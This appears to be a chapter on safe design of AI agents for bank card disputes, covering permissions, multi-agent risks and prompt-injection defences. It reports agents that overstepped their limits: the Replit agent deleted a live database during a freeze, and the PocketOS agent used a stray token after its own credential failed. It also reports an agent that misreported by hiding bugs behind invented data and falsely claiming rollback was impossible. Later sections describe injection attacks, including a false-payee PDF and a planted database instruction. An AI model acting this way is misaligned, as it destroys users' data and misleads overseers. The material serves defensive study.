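Falling back to manual work requires people who can still do it. At GKN, an engineer can run the package and the generated scripts without the agent, but Pradas-Gómez and colleagues warn that engineers may lose skills they once developed through routine work. The bank's agent decides 6,000 small disputes a month. If each takes an employee 20 minutes, switching the agent off adds 2,000 hours of work a month, enough for about twelve full-time employees. A bank without that spare capacity should plan which cases to handle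 first, starting with those closest to their deadlines.

### Several agents on one task

A designer can also divide a task among several agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a team behaves as safely as one agent using the same model. Each team had a manager, which divided the work, and eight coders, which could not message one another. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Claude models.

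In one task, the agents built software to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The instructions asked for software that caught at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the software had to treat at least 27. Even with no unnecessary treatment, the average cost would be

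(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445

The agents therefore had to choose between the two goals. The share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for a single agent with Claude Mythos Preview, 36 points lower with Opus 4.7 and 35 points lower with Opus 4.6. The gap was five points or less with the other two models.

In a second task, the agents built a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. A bank therefore can't predict a team's behavior from tests of a single agent, or from the same team's results on a different task.

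The researchers then changed how the teams worked. The table shows the average gain in safety score over the unmodified team, in percentage points, across all five models.

| Arrangement | Sepsis | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
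| Team with both a lead and a specification | 31.8 | 8.5 |

The safety lead was a coder who was responsible for the whole system and could change any file. The manager wrote the specification before dividing the work. Combining a safety lead with this early specification was the most reliable remedy, while each alone gave uneven results. Group chat helped some models on the sepsis task but not others. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably close the gap, even when their instructions emphasized safety.

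Srinivasan and colleagues attribute the sepsis gap mainly to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete system and to notice that it missed patients. When they did notice, they more often ignored the problem, explained it away or left it to another agent. Differences in testing, noticing and attempted fixes accounted for 84% of the average gap between teams and single agents on the sepsis task, but only 16% on the recommender task. The researchers observed these behaviors rather than assigning them at random, so even the 84% figure does not prove that the behaviors caused the gap. The tasks also forced a choice between safety and cost, so the results show that teams chose differently from single agents, but not that teams were less competent.

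To handle a disputed charge, a bank might give one agent the customer's message, another the correspondence with the shop, and a third the credit. Each could do its part well without any of them noticing that the case concerned the wrong charge. The bank should use one agent for the whole dispute until it has evidence that a team does better. If it divides the work, one agent should be responsible for the complete case and be able to send it back, and all the agents should work from the same written rules.

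### Does a rigid workflow waste a capable model?

Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* argues for moving orchestration into the model. When Claude can write code that combines tool calls, it can decide which results to keep and what to do next. On BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, letting Opus 4.6 filter its own tool results raised accuracy from 45.3% to 61.6%. A designer who hard-codes every step would miss gains like this and might have to redo the work whenever a better model arrives.

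Results from He and colleagues suggest that a bank can have firm rules without giving up this judgment. In Soteria, the verified plan guides the model, but the model can still choose other tools. A monitor blocks any call that breaks a rule. With Opus 4.6, Soteria completed 88% of the tau-bench airline tasks without a violation, compared with 56% for the best alternative tested. On the shop tasks, it completed 90.4%, compared with 46.5%. The airline tasks cost about 80 cents each, more than twice as much as with the best alternative.

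The absence of rule violations is less impressive than the gain in completed tasks, because the monitor enforced the same formal rules that the researchers used to count violations, and they corrected some of those rules while auditing the results. They also ran the models at low reasoning effort, so models that reason for longer may benefit less. In tests with two smaller models, verifying the plans barely changed the success rate, and adding the monitor produced a larger gain. A bank could therefore start with the monitor, which needs the formal rules but not a verified plan.

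Structure can still stop an agent from finishing a task. On 43 longer tasks with files and documents, Opus 4.6 completed 30.2% without controls and 18.6% with Soteria. In the runs without controls, however, it completed only 11.6% of the tasks without breaking a rule. Whether the lost completions matter depends on what the broken rules protect.

Reading and searching can usually stay in a free loop, because a poor search wastes time but changes no records. A free loop was reasonable at GKN for a similar reason, since the agent produced files that an engineer could inspect before anyone ran the simulation. The dispute agent can also work freely within Assess, where it compares the receipt with the customer's claim and may find something the designer never considered, but it should not be free to decide the transition to Post credit.

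## Permissions and the deletion of a production database at Replit

An orchestrator can stop the dispute agent from posting a credit without approval only if the agent has no other route to the ledger. The agent's permissions determine which routes it has. In July 2025, a coding agent that Replit's customers use to build software through chat deleted a customer's live database, and written instructions were the only safeguard against this.

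The customer, SaaStr, was a community for people in the software business and not a regulated firm. Its founder, the investor Jason Lemkin, was testing whether he could build a commercial app without a developer.

### The deletion and the recovery

Lemkin started posting daily reports on July 13, the fourth day of the project, according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. By July 17 he was complaining that the agent hid bugs behind invented data and false reports. He had also declared a freeze, during which the agent was to change nothing without permission. SaaStr's *Replit's new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding*, the customer's account, counts eleven warnings in capital letters. On the ninth day, Lemkin found that the agent had deleted the live records of 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies, according to Tom's Hardware's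 *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*.

The agent could delete the production database because Replit apps then used one database for both testing and live data, and the agent had direct access to it. Lemkin had assumed there were two databases. After some queries returned no data, the agent ran the commands that deleted the database.

When Lemkin asked why, the agent wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking". This is weak evidence of the cause, since a model's account of its own reasoning can be wrong. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) quotes the agent as saying it had destroyed "months of work", which is hard to reconcile with the project being nine days old.

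The agent also wrote that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin nearly lost the data because of this false claim, but he recovered it himself. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, explained that the agent had lacked access to the right internal documentation. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* (2025) points out that Replit's public quick-start guide already described a rollback that covered database changes, so Lemkin could have checked the agent's claim.

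The Stack also calls "production" a grand word for a test project, and notes that Lemkin never published his full prompts. Outsiders therefore can't reconstruct the exact sequence of commands. The agent's access is not in dispute, since Masad wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible".

Replit began separating test and live databases automatically, improved its restore functions and gave the agent access to the documentation. It also announced a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that a planning mode would enforce a freeze.

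According to Replit's *Development and production*, the agent can no longer modify the live database directly. It can read most apps' live data through a replica, a continuously updated copy that accepts no changes. The agent's work can still affect live data when the user publishes a new version of the app. Replit then applies the agent's structural changes to the live database, after flagging possible data loss and asking for approval. If the agent has renamed a column and the user doesn't confirm that only the name changed, the column's data is lost. The published app can also write to the live database, so a mistake in the agent's code could delete records. The user now decides when to publish but may not read the code first.

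### Why an instruction is not a permission

The freeze that Lemkin declared in the chat became part of the history hₜ, from which the model draws its next action. An instruction there can make a destructive command less likely, but it can't make one impossible. Suppose the warnings cut the chance of such a command to 1 in 10,000 per tool call. Over 5,000 calls, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

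Repeating the warning may lower this figure, but nobody can calculate by how much.

A permission takes effect after the model has chosen its action. The database checks the rights of the account that sent the command, so a delete command from a read-only account fails regardless of what the history contains. This protection works only if the agent has no access to an account with broader rights.

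### PocketOS and the forgotten token

On April 24, 2026, an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which provides software that car rental firms use for bookings. Crane gives the founder's account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, and its instructions prohibited destructive commands. While working in a test environment, it ran into a credential that did not match. It then found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume that held live data at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the volume's backups.

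PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but the token gave full access to the company's Railway account. Crane wrote that Railway offered no narrower tokens. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replied for Railway that narrower tokens did exist but that the process for creating one did not make the choice obvious.

PocketOS first restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent that Saturday helping rental firms rebuild bookings from payment records and emails. Railway, which also keeps off-site disaster backups, recovered the data by April 27, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

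### What would have stopped the deletions

| Control | Replit | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Separate test and live environments | Would have confined the damage to test data | Already in place, but the token worked in both |
| Read-only or narrow credentials | Would have blocked the deletion | Would have blocked it, if the token had covered only domains |
| Gateway rule on destructive commands | Would have blocked it, if every command went through the gateway | Would have failed, unless the gateway was the only route to Railway |
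| Backups the agent cannot reach | Would have limited the loss, not prevented it | Would have limited the loss, not prevented it |

Separate environments therefore need separate credentials. A bank that gives its dispute agent a test ledger should make sure that no token in the test environment grants access to the real ledger.

A gateway rule that searches database commands for the word DELETE will miss TRUNCATE, which empties a whole table, and an UPDATE that overwrites every row. It will also miss a deletion inside a script that the agent wrote earlier. Allowing only listed commands is safer, because the gateway then also blocks commands its designer did not think of.

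Backups need their own permissions because restoring one can also destroy data. Replit's *Data recovery* describes how a user can restore the live database to any second in its saved history, which covers seven days by default. The restore replaces the current data, and the user can then restore to an earlier point but not a later one. An agent with permission to restore could erase a week of records by choosing the wrong date. Replit limits restores to people with edit access, and rolling back the agent's own work never changes the live database.

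A bank can't use rollback to correct a single wrong credit, because restoring yesterday's ledger would erase every other customer's transactions since then. It has to post a correcting entry instead. Rollback helps when an agent has damaged whole tables, but only if somebody notices in time. Seven days of history would not cover an error that a cardholder first sees on her monthly statement.

### Separation of duties

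Companies had to control access to live systems long before agents existed, because a programmer who can change the accounting software unnoticed can also change the accounts. In the US, the PCAOB's *AS 2201* (2007) sets the rules for auditing a company's internal control over financial reporting. ITGI, an IT governance body, lists program changes and access to programs and data among the control objectives for the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the law that requires these audits.

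The main principle for software changes is separation of duties. Whoever implements a change must not authorize it, and someone independent should move it into the live system (Wolters Kluwer, 2024). This also applies when an automated tool moves the change. ISACA's *A Candid Look at the Shifting Landscape of Change Management for Audit* advises auditors to check who has access to the live system and who can alter the rules that enforce the separation.

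Replit's agent wrote the code and could run commands on live data without anyone's approval. A listed company that kept its accounts in such a database would have a serious control weakness, even if the agent never deleted anything.

Agents also make it easy to satisfy the principle only on paper. If a bank engineer asks an agent to change the dispute software and then approves the result, the agent has implemented the change and a person has authorized it, but the engineer has approved her own request. A second employee should review the change. A second agent running the same model is a weaker substitute because it may make the same mistakes.

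### Autonomy, agency and reversibility

Safin and Balta rate agents on two five-level scales. Autonomy measures how much the agent does without a person, and agency measures what it can perceive and affect. They adapted the autonomy scale from earlier work and added the agency scale. An agent can be at different levels on the two scales, so the levels in each row below need not go together.

| Level | Autonomy: the person's role | Agency: what the agent can do |
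|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator, who orders each subtask | Work only with the text it receives |
| 2 | Collaborator, who works back and forth with the agent | Use safe local tools, such as a program that checks forms |
| 3 | Consultant, who confirms the agent's plan | Read outside systems |
| 4 | Approver, who approves consequential actions | Make changes that are cheap to undo, such as drafts |
| 5 | Observer, who watches and can step in | Make changes that are costly to undo, such as payments |

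Lemkin had demanded that the agent ask for his approval before every change, but the software did not enforce this, so in practice he was only an observer.

Safin and Balta argue that the two scales constrain each other. The more an agent does alone, the fewer of its errors a person can correct, so it should have less power to act. An agent that scans new legislation and posts summaries can run unattended because it changes no official records. An agent that files contracts on its own would need much higher reliability. The paper draws this trade-off as curves but does not measure it.

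Reversibility belongs to the agency scale because it depends on the tool and on how hard its effects are to undo, not on who approved the action. Until April 2026, a Railway customer who deleted a volume from the dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but the same deletion through the API took effect immediately. A careful engineer using the API would have lost the data just as the agent did. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the API. This moves the deletion from level 5 to level 4 on Safin and Balta's scale without changing who may order it.

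Approval makes a wrong action less likely, while reversibility makes it less costly. Suppose 2% of the credits that the dispute agent proposes are wrong, the reviewer catches 75% of those, and the bank can take back 80% of the wrong credits that get through. For credits of $240, the expected loss per credit is

0.02 × 0.25 × 0.20 × $240 = $0.24

It is $1.20 with approval alone and $4.80 with neither control. This assumes that errors the reviewer misses are as easy to undo as the rest. If a reviewer's approval makes the credit final at once, the bank loses most of the protection from the second control.

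### Provisioning, fencing and staging tools

Safin and Balta describe three ways to limit agency. One is tool provisioning, which means choosing which tools the agent has. The same model might have read-only access to a database in one deployment and write access in another.

Tool fencing limits what an agent can do with a tool it keeps, such as which records the tool can reach or which values it accepts. The tool's own code enforces these limits, so a call that exceeds them fails before it has any effect. For example, the dispute agent's credit tool could accept only a case number, since ordinary code looks up the rest.

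Write staging holds a change as a draft until somebody commits it. If a system has no draft state, a designer can build a staging area in front of it, though this adds some delay.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent sorts a public-sector organization's incoming PDFs, emails and receipts and sends each to the responsible unit. The agent reads case records through the organization's existing interface, and fencing blocks any write outside this task. The designers provisioned two new tools, one to extract text from documents and one to send email. The email tool raised the agent from level 3 to level 4. The designers considered staging the emails but decided against it because the recipients could correct a mistake.

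That decision makes sense for a receipt, because somebody can forward it if it goes to the wrong office. It is harder to defend for a letter about a citizen's illness, because nobody can undo the disclosure once the wrong office has read it. The same tool can therefore be at level 4 for one document and level 5 for another.

The PocketOS incident shows that a list of provisioned tools can understate what an agent can do. The agent had no dedicated tool for deleting volumes, but it could send requests directly to Railway, and the token authorized the deletion. The dispute agent should therefore not have a command line, and its access tokens should stay inside the connectors, where the model can't read them.

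### A permission table for the dispute agent

A bank could write the agent's permissions as follows. The agent has access only to the tools in the table, so the mortgage files need no entry.

| Tool | Records reachable | Amount limit | Reversible? | Approval required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List transactions | This cardholder's card account, last 90 days | None | Changes nothing | None |
| Read address | This cardholder's address | None | Changes nothing | None |
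| Ask customer | This cardholder, once per case | None | No | None |
| Ask shop for proof | The shop behind the disputed charge, twice per case | None | No | None |
| Draft credit | The disputed charge and the account that paid it | The disputed amount | Yes, by deleting the draft | None |
| Post credit | This case's draft credit | $100 without approval | While pending; afterwards only through a correcting entry | Employee above $100 |
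| Send outcome | This cardholder | None | No | Employee for refusals above $100 |

Requiring approval for refusals covers a gap in the $100 limit, which applies only to credits. If the agent wrongly refuses a $2,000 claim, the limit doesn't apply, but the customer still loses $2,000.

A limit on each credit also does not cap the total. The bank's 6,000 small disputes a month average $40, so an agent that granted every claim would post about $8,000 a day in credits. The gateway could hold further credits once the daily total reaches $12,000. This leaves room for a busy day but would stop an agent that started crediting every message.

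### Access by role or by task

Banks usually give employees access by role. Everyone in the disputes department can read card transactions for any customer, since any customer might file a dispute. If the dispute agent gets the same role, it can read every customer's card transactions on every run.

Per-task access is narrower than access through the role. When a case opens, the orchestrator requests a token that works only for that cardholder and expires after a set time. Suppose the bank has one million cardholders and receives 10,000 disputes a month, each open for 15 days on average, so about 5,000 cases are open at any time. A single run that went wrong could reach all one million accounts under the role, but only one with a per-task token. All the tokens together would reach only 0.5% of accounts. A stolen token is also less useful because it soon expires.

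The orchestrator has to take the account number from the bank's case record, because if the model supplied it, a misread name could open another customer's file. The token can expire while the case waits for the shop to reply, and the orchestrator can request a new one when the reply arrives.

Roles still have advantages. An auditor can check one list of rights much more easily than 10,000 tokens a month, and a fault in the program that issues tokens would stop every case. A bank can combine the two by using the role to set the maximum rights and the token to grant only those that a case needs. Some institutions already do something similar for people. For example, a policy from NNMC, a college, discourages developer accounts on live systems but allows developers access when they need to make emergency changes.

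Either method requires the agent to have its own identity. In *The Integrator Advantage*, Koch and Wellbrock (2026) advise against running an agent through a shared account or permanently under an employee's name, and recommend credentials that the company can revoke. They cite a survey in which 68% of organizations could not clearly distinguish their agents' actions from people's. If an agent works under an employee's login, the bank can't cut off the agent without also locking out the employee, and it can't check separation of duties.

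### What narrow permissions cost

Narrow permissions also block legitimate work. In *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, a thread on Replit's forum, a user accepts the reasons for separating the databases but finds the separation "a little annoying" during active development. Another user suggests connecting the live app to the test database, which would recreate the arrangement that exposed Lemkin's data.

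Suppose 3% of the bank's 10,000 monthly disputes need a record outside the agent's permissions, such as a second card on a joint account. At ten minutes each, these 300 requests take employees 50 hours a month. The disputes team will soon ask for a permanent exception that lets the agent read every account. This would save the 50 hours but remove the protection from the other 97% of cases.

A better approach is to record the refused calls and look for patterns. If 200 of the 300 requests concern joint accounts, the bank can add one rule for joint accounts and handle the other 100 requests manually in about 17 hours. Any wider exception should have an owner and an expiry date. Read access should be granted as carefully as write access. A read-only replica would have prevented the deletion at Replit, but at a bank it could still expose customers' mortgage files to an agent that doesn't need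 them.

Koch and Wellbrock suggest giving an agent more autonomy in stages. The agent first only reads and drafts, then prepares changes for approval, and finally handles standard cases alone while passing every deviation to a person. A bank can move one row of the permission table at a time through these stages, based on its own test results.

The designer also has to decide what happens after a refusal. A blocked call can lead a model to look for a workaround, as when the PocketOS agent used the forgotten token after its own credential had failed. When the gateway refuses a call from the dispute agent, the orchestrator should end the step and pass the case to an employee, so that the model has no chance to try something else.

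## Keeping untrusted text from steering tool calls with CaMeL

An agent can misuse its own permissions. The dispute agent is allowed to post credits of up to $100 without approval, so if a sentence in a shop's PDF leads the model to post one, the credit passes every permission check. Edoardo Debenedetti, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues presented CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). CaMeL limits which text can influence an agent's choice of tool calls.

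### Why a credit score has no such problem

A dishonest loan applicant can falsify the input x of a default score but can't change the function f. The dispute agent has no such separation, because its history hₜ holds the bank's instructions and the shop's PDF as the same kind of text. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains that he named the problem after SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a field meant for data. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately. Willison knew of no reliable way to do the same inside a language model. A researcher at OWASP, a software security organization, still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" in June 2026, according to Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher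 Warns*. Security researchers have repeatedly made such attacks work on products in everyday use, as Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*

### Two models and an interpreter

CaMeL builds on a pattern that Willison proposed in 2023, which divides the agent's work between two language models. The planning model uses the user's request and descriptions of the tools to write a complete program in a restricted form of Python. It never receives the content of any document. The reading model reads documents and answers questions about them but has no tools.

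An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. When a step requires understanding a document, the interpreter passes the text to the reading model with a question and a required answer format, such as an email address. It stores the answer in a variable that the program can use but the planning model never reads. An instruction hidden in the document can therefore affect the answer, but it can't add a step to the program.

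This separation alone still lets an attacker change the data passed to a tool, a gap that Willison credits the CaMeL researchers with finding. Suppose a user asks the agent to find Bob's address in her last email and send him a reminder. An attacker who wrote part of that email could make the reading model return a different address, and the program would send the reminder there. CaMeL closes the gap by tagging every value with its source and who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their tags. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy and runs the call, refuses it or asks the user. Tool fencing restricts which values a tool accepts, and an origin policy also restricts where those values may come from.

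The split also has a privacy benefit. Reading is easier than planning, so a bank could run a small reading model on its own servers. The supplier of the planning model would then never receive the customers' documents.

### A false payee in a dispute

CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, which makes sense for a personal assistant. A bank can't do the same with a cardholder's message, because the cardholder may be lying or someone else may have taken over her email account. The bank should treat the message as untrusted data and use its own standing instruction for handling disputes as the trusted request. The planning model then needs to write only one program for all disputes, and employees can review it before use.

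Suppose the customer who never received her lamp has since closed the card account that paid for it. The guard on Post credit would normally require the credit to go to that account, so the agent has to find another one. A careless version of the program could look like this:

```
charge    = find_charge(case)
receipt   = ask_shop_for_proof(charge.shop)
delivered = read(receipt, "Did the lamp reach the customer?", yes_or_no)
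account   = read(receipt + case.letter, "Where should the refund go?", account_number)

if delivered == "no":
    post_credit(account, charge.amount)
```

A thief who has broken into the shop's email sends a PDF confirming that the lamp never arrived and listing the thief's own account number for the refund. The reading model returns that number. The bank's policy allows a credit only if the amount comes from the ledger and the account number comes from the bank's customer records. The amount passes, but the account number is tagged as coming from the shop's PDF, so the interpreter blocks the call.

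The interpreter can block the call without detecting that the PDF is an attack. It would also block the call if the reading model had correctly extracted the customer's new account number from her letter, because the model read the PDF in the same step. To allow legitimate calls, the program should use ordinary code to look up the new account in the customer records.

### What the guarantee covers

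*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) defines a system as CaMeL-secure under a set of policies S if it has control-flow integrity and enforces S on every tool call. A system has control-flow integrity if it only follows a program determined by the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as the tool descriptions. Untrusted data can still determine which of the program's branches runs.

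If S is empty, only control-flow integrity remains. The thief in the example would get the money, because the program already contained a call to post a credit. The bank's protection against a false payee depends entirely on a policy that somebody at the bank has to write.

Even with the right policies, CaMeL does not guarantee that the data is true. The program is supposed to use the shop's receipt to decide whether the customer gets her money. If the shop forges a receipt with her correct address, the variable "delivered" becomes "yes" and the program refuses her claim, still following its plan and breaking no policy. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call this branch steering, where an attacker uses false content to choose among paths already in the program.

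Branches can also hide where a value came from. Suppose a program sets the credit limit to $500 if the PDF describes the customer as a business and to $100 otherwise. Both numbers are the bank's constants, so their tags look trustworthy, even though the PDF's content determines which one is used. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal analysis, concludes that tags that track data but not control flow are insufficient for some programs. A stricter interpreter could tag everything inside a branch with the sources of the branch's condition. In the dispute program, it would tag every credit with the shop's PDF, and the bank would have to write an exception for the decision to pay. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) observes that such systems often relax their guarantees to stay usable, and that reviewers should examine these relaxations closely.

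The guarantee also doesn't automatically extend to a team of agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team in which one agent read a database of job applicants, another sent messages and a lead agent coordinated them. All three ran CaMeL with no policies. The user asked the team to send a colleague a summary of the applicants, but the researchers had planted an instruction in the database. The lead agent included the summary in its request to the messaging agent, whose planning model treated the whole request as its user's instruction. As a result, the messaging agent also emailed the summary to an outsider.

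The researchers prove that this weakness is general. Under mild assumptions about what users can ask for, no team of two or more such agents has control-flow integrity if any of its tools returns untrusted data. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, makes agents pass instructions and data to each other separately and keeps the tags attached. The weakness is another reason for a bank to give each dispute to a single agent.

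### Results on AgentDojo

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the main public test for these defenses. It has 97 tasks in four simulated settings: an office, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and online banking. Each task is paired with every attacker goal in its setting. The banking setting has 16 tasks, such as paying a bill stored in a file, and nine attacker goals, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account, which makes 144 tests. The four settings together have 629. A later version adds attacks on the office setting, bringing the total to 949. Ordinary code grades the final state of the accounts and mailboxes, because an injection could fool a language model acting as judge.

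*Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) includes CaMeL's published results with GPT-4o in a comparison. With CaMeL, GPT-4o completed 53.6% of the tasks (±10 percentage points), and no attacks succeeded. In Bhagwatkar and colleagues' own runs without a defense, it completed 83.0%, and 57.7% of attacks succeeded.

Other researchers have reproduced CaMeL's security but not always its task completion. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defense, tested an adapted version of CaMeL's released code. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. Task completion can depend heavily on small details of the setup. Before a tool runs, the planning model has to write the code that will process the tool's output, so it needs to know the output's format. Peters-Gill and colleagues had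 to add these formats to the tool descriptions to get reasonable results.

They also tested newer models on a version of AgentDojo that divides each task among several agents. The table shows the share of 949 attacks that succeeded against each model.

| Model | Without CaMeL | With CaMeL on each agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
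| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% |

With multi-CaMeL, no attack succeeded against any model. Flash Lite's low attack success rate without CaMeL probably reflects limited ability more than resistance to attacks. It completed only 28% of the ordinary tasks, and a model that weak will often fail to carry out an attacker's instructions as well.

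CaMeL reduces task completion less for stronger models. In a separate test of 112 multi-step professional tasks, it lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, but by 13.4 points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. A drop of about 13 points on the bank's 10,000 monthly disputes would send about 1,300 more cases to employees each month, adding over 430 hours of work at 20 minutes per case.

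The extra computing cost is small by comparison. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that CaMeL used about 2.8 times as much input text and 2.7 times as much output as an undefended agent. If computing for each dispute costs 15 cents without CaMeL, it would cost about 42 cents with it, adding $2,700 a month.

These results provide little evidence about origin policies, because Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL without any policies. They explain that any choice of policies would have been arbitrary and determined the results.

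### Where CaMeL gets in the way

A policy that blocks payments to false payees can also block legitimate payments. In AgentDojo's bill-paying task, the payee's details are in the bill, which is an untrusted file. An agent that may pay only accounts from trusted records can't complete the task without asking the user. Users also have to write and maintain the policies, a limitation Willison quotes from the CaMeL paper. He worries that people who face constant approval requests will start approving everything.

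The dispute agent needs few policies because it has only seven tools. An office assistant that can send files, book travel and make payments needs many more policies, and each new tool requires another decision about which sources to trust.

False content can also reach the people who supervise the agent. If the reading model summarizes the shop's PDF for the employee who approves the $240 credit, the summary can repeat a lie from the PDF or leave out an inconvenient fact. The bank should show the employee the original document next to the summary and mark the source of each claim in the summary.

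CaMeL works worst when the agent can't know which steps a task requires until it has read untrusted text, such as when a user asks it to do everything on a to-do list it hasn't opened. According to *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026), only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to revise its plan along the way. AgentDyn's 60 tasks all require this and average 7.1 steps, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo. Each task also contains a helpful third-party instruction, such as a prompt to log in on a checkout page. CaMeL completed far fewer of these tasks than its AgentDojo results would suggest.

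In a dispute, the shop might similarly reply that it needs an order number before it can search its records. If the program has no branch for this reasonable request, it can only pass the case to an employee.

A planner can include more branches in advance. Foerster and colleagues applied CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen, where each click depends on what appears next. Their programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five tool calls and four branches on AgentDojo. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance that leading models achieve without the restriction. A bank's disputes would be easier to plan for because they mostly follow a few known routes.

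### Filters

A filter examines each tool result before the agent's model reads it, and removes or flags text that looks like an injected instruction. Filters are easier to install than CaMeL because the agent's loop stays the same.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues report some of the best results for this approach. Their filter is a language model that rewrites each tool result to remove the suspicious parts. On AgentDojo, it stopped every attack while GPT-4o completed 74.1% of the tasks, about 20 points more than CaMeL's published result. It also stopped every attack they added to tau-bench, without reducing the number of tasks completed.

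The same researchers then used a language model to revise the attacks after each failure. In AgentDojo's Slack setting, 30% of attacks now got past their filter, and 75.5% got past PromptArmor, a competing defense. They concluded that the standard attacks were too weak to distinguish good defenses from bad ones.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave its attacker much less information. The attacker learned only whether each attempt had succeeded, and had six rounds to improve. A filter called PIGuard had stopped every standard attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but 28% of the revised attacks succeeded. With PIGuard or another filter in place, the agent also completed a quarter to a half fewer ordinary tasks, because the filters removed text it needed.

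Attacks on PIGuard succeeded most often (54% of the time) when the user had left the choice of action to a document, compared with 17% when the user had specified everything. In the first kind of task, an attacker can write the injection as ordinary information. The thief's line about where refunds go, for example, contains no command and could have been written by an honest shop. A filter that looks for commands would probably let it through, but an origin policy would still stop the payment.

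### Training the model to resist

Developers can also train a model to follow its user and ignore instructions in the data it reads. One method puts instructions and data in separate, marked parts of the input and trains the model to follow only the instructions part. Another uses pairs of responses and trains the model to prefer the response that ignores the injected text.

Recent models resist attacks much better than those of 2024. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL and completed 87% of the ordinary tasks. This is the strongest argument for relying on training, because the bank gets the protection without completing fewer tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that the result may reflect the limited range of attacks in the benchmark.

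Attacks are harder to resist when people adapt them. Dziemian and colleagues ran a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, mostly from 2025. To succeed, an attack had to cause a harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, leave no sign of it in the agent's reply. Some attacks succeeded against every model, including one that Meta had trained specifically to resist injections. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

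Even the lowest rate is a problem if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability 0.005, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts is

1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Unlike a thief writing to a bank, the participants could read the agent's conversation before writing the attack and knew exactly which tool call they wanted. Most of the models also ran with their reasoning turned off. The rates are therefore too high as estimates for a current dispute agent, but successes accumulated steadily throughout the competition, so attackers were not running out of ideas.

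Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. A large collection can mostly repeat one attack, so the model learns little about others.

### Adding origin checks to the dispute agent

The bank's state machine already fixes the permitted order of steps, so the bank can get most of CaMeL's benefit by tagging values and having the gateway check the tags. There is some evidence that this kind of check only slightly reduces task completion. Ma and colleagues tested ROPE, which accepts a sensitive value only if it traces back to the user and does not require a complete program in advance. ROPE reduced task completion by at most seven percentage points, and attacks on it succeeded in no more than 11% of cases for any type of task. CaMeL was the most effective of the ten defenses tested, but it reduced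 task completion the most on four of five models. Ma also led the design of ROPE, so an independent test would be useful.

For the dispute agent, the rules could be as follows:

| Value in a tool call | Permitted source |
|---|---|
| Account that receives the credit | Ledger or customer records |
| Amount of the credit | Ledger |
| Shop to contact | Merchant's entry in the ledger |
| Address for messages to the customer | Customer records |
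| Text of the outcome message | Bank's template, with a reason from a fixed list |

The last rule prevents a less obvious theft. If the model wrote the message freely, an injection in the shop's PDF could add a fake phone number for "the bank's refund department", and the customer would trust it because the message really came from her bank.

A filter and a well-trained model are still worth having because they reduce how often the reading model returns a wrong answer. None of these defenses can detect a forged receipt that contains no instruction and looks genuine. When a claim depends on the receipt, the bank needs evidence from a source the shop doesn't control, such as the delivery company's record.

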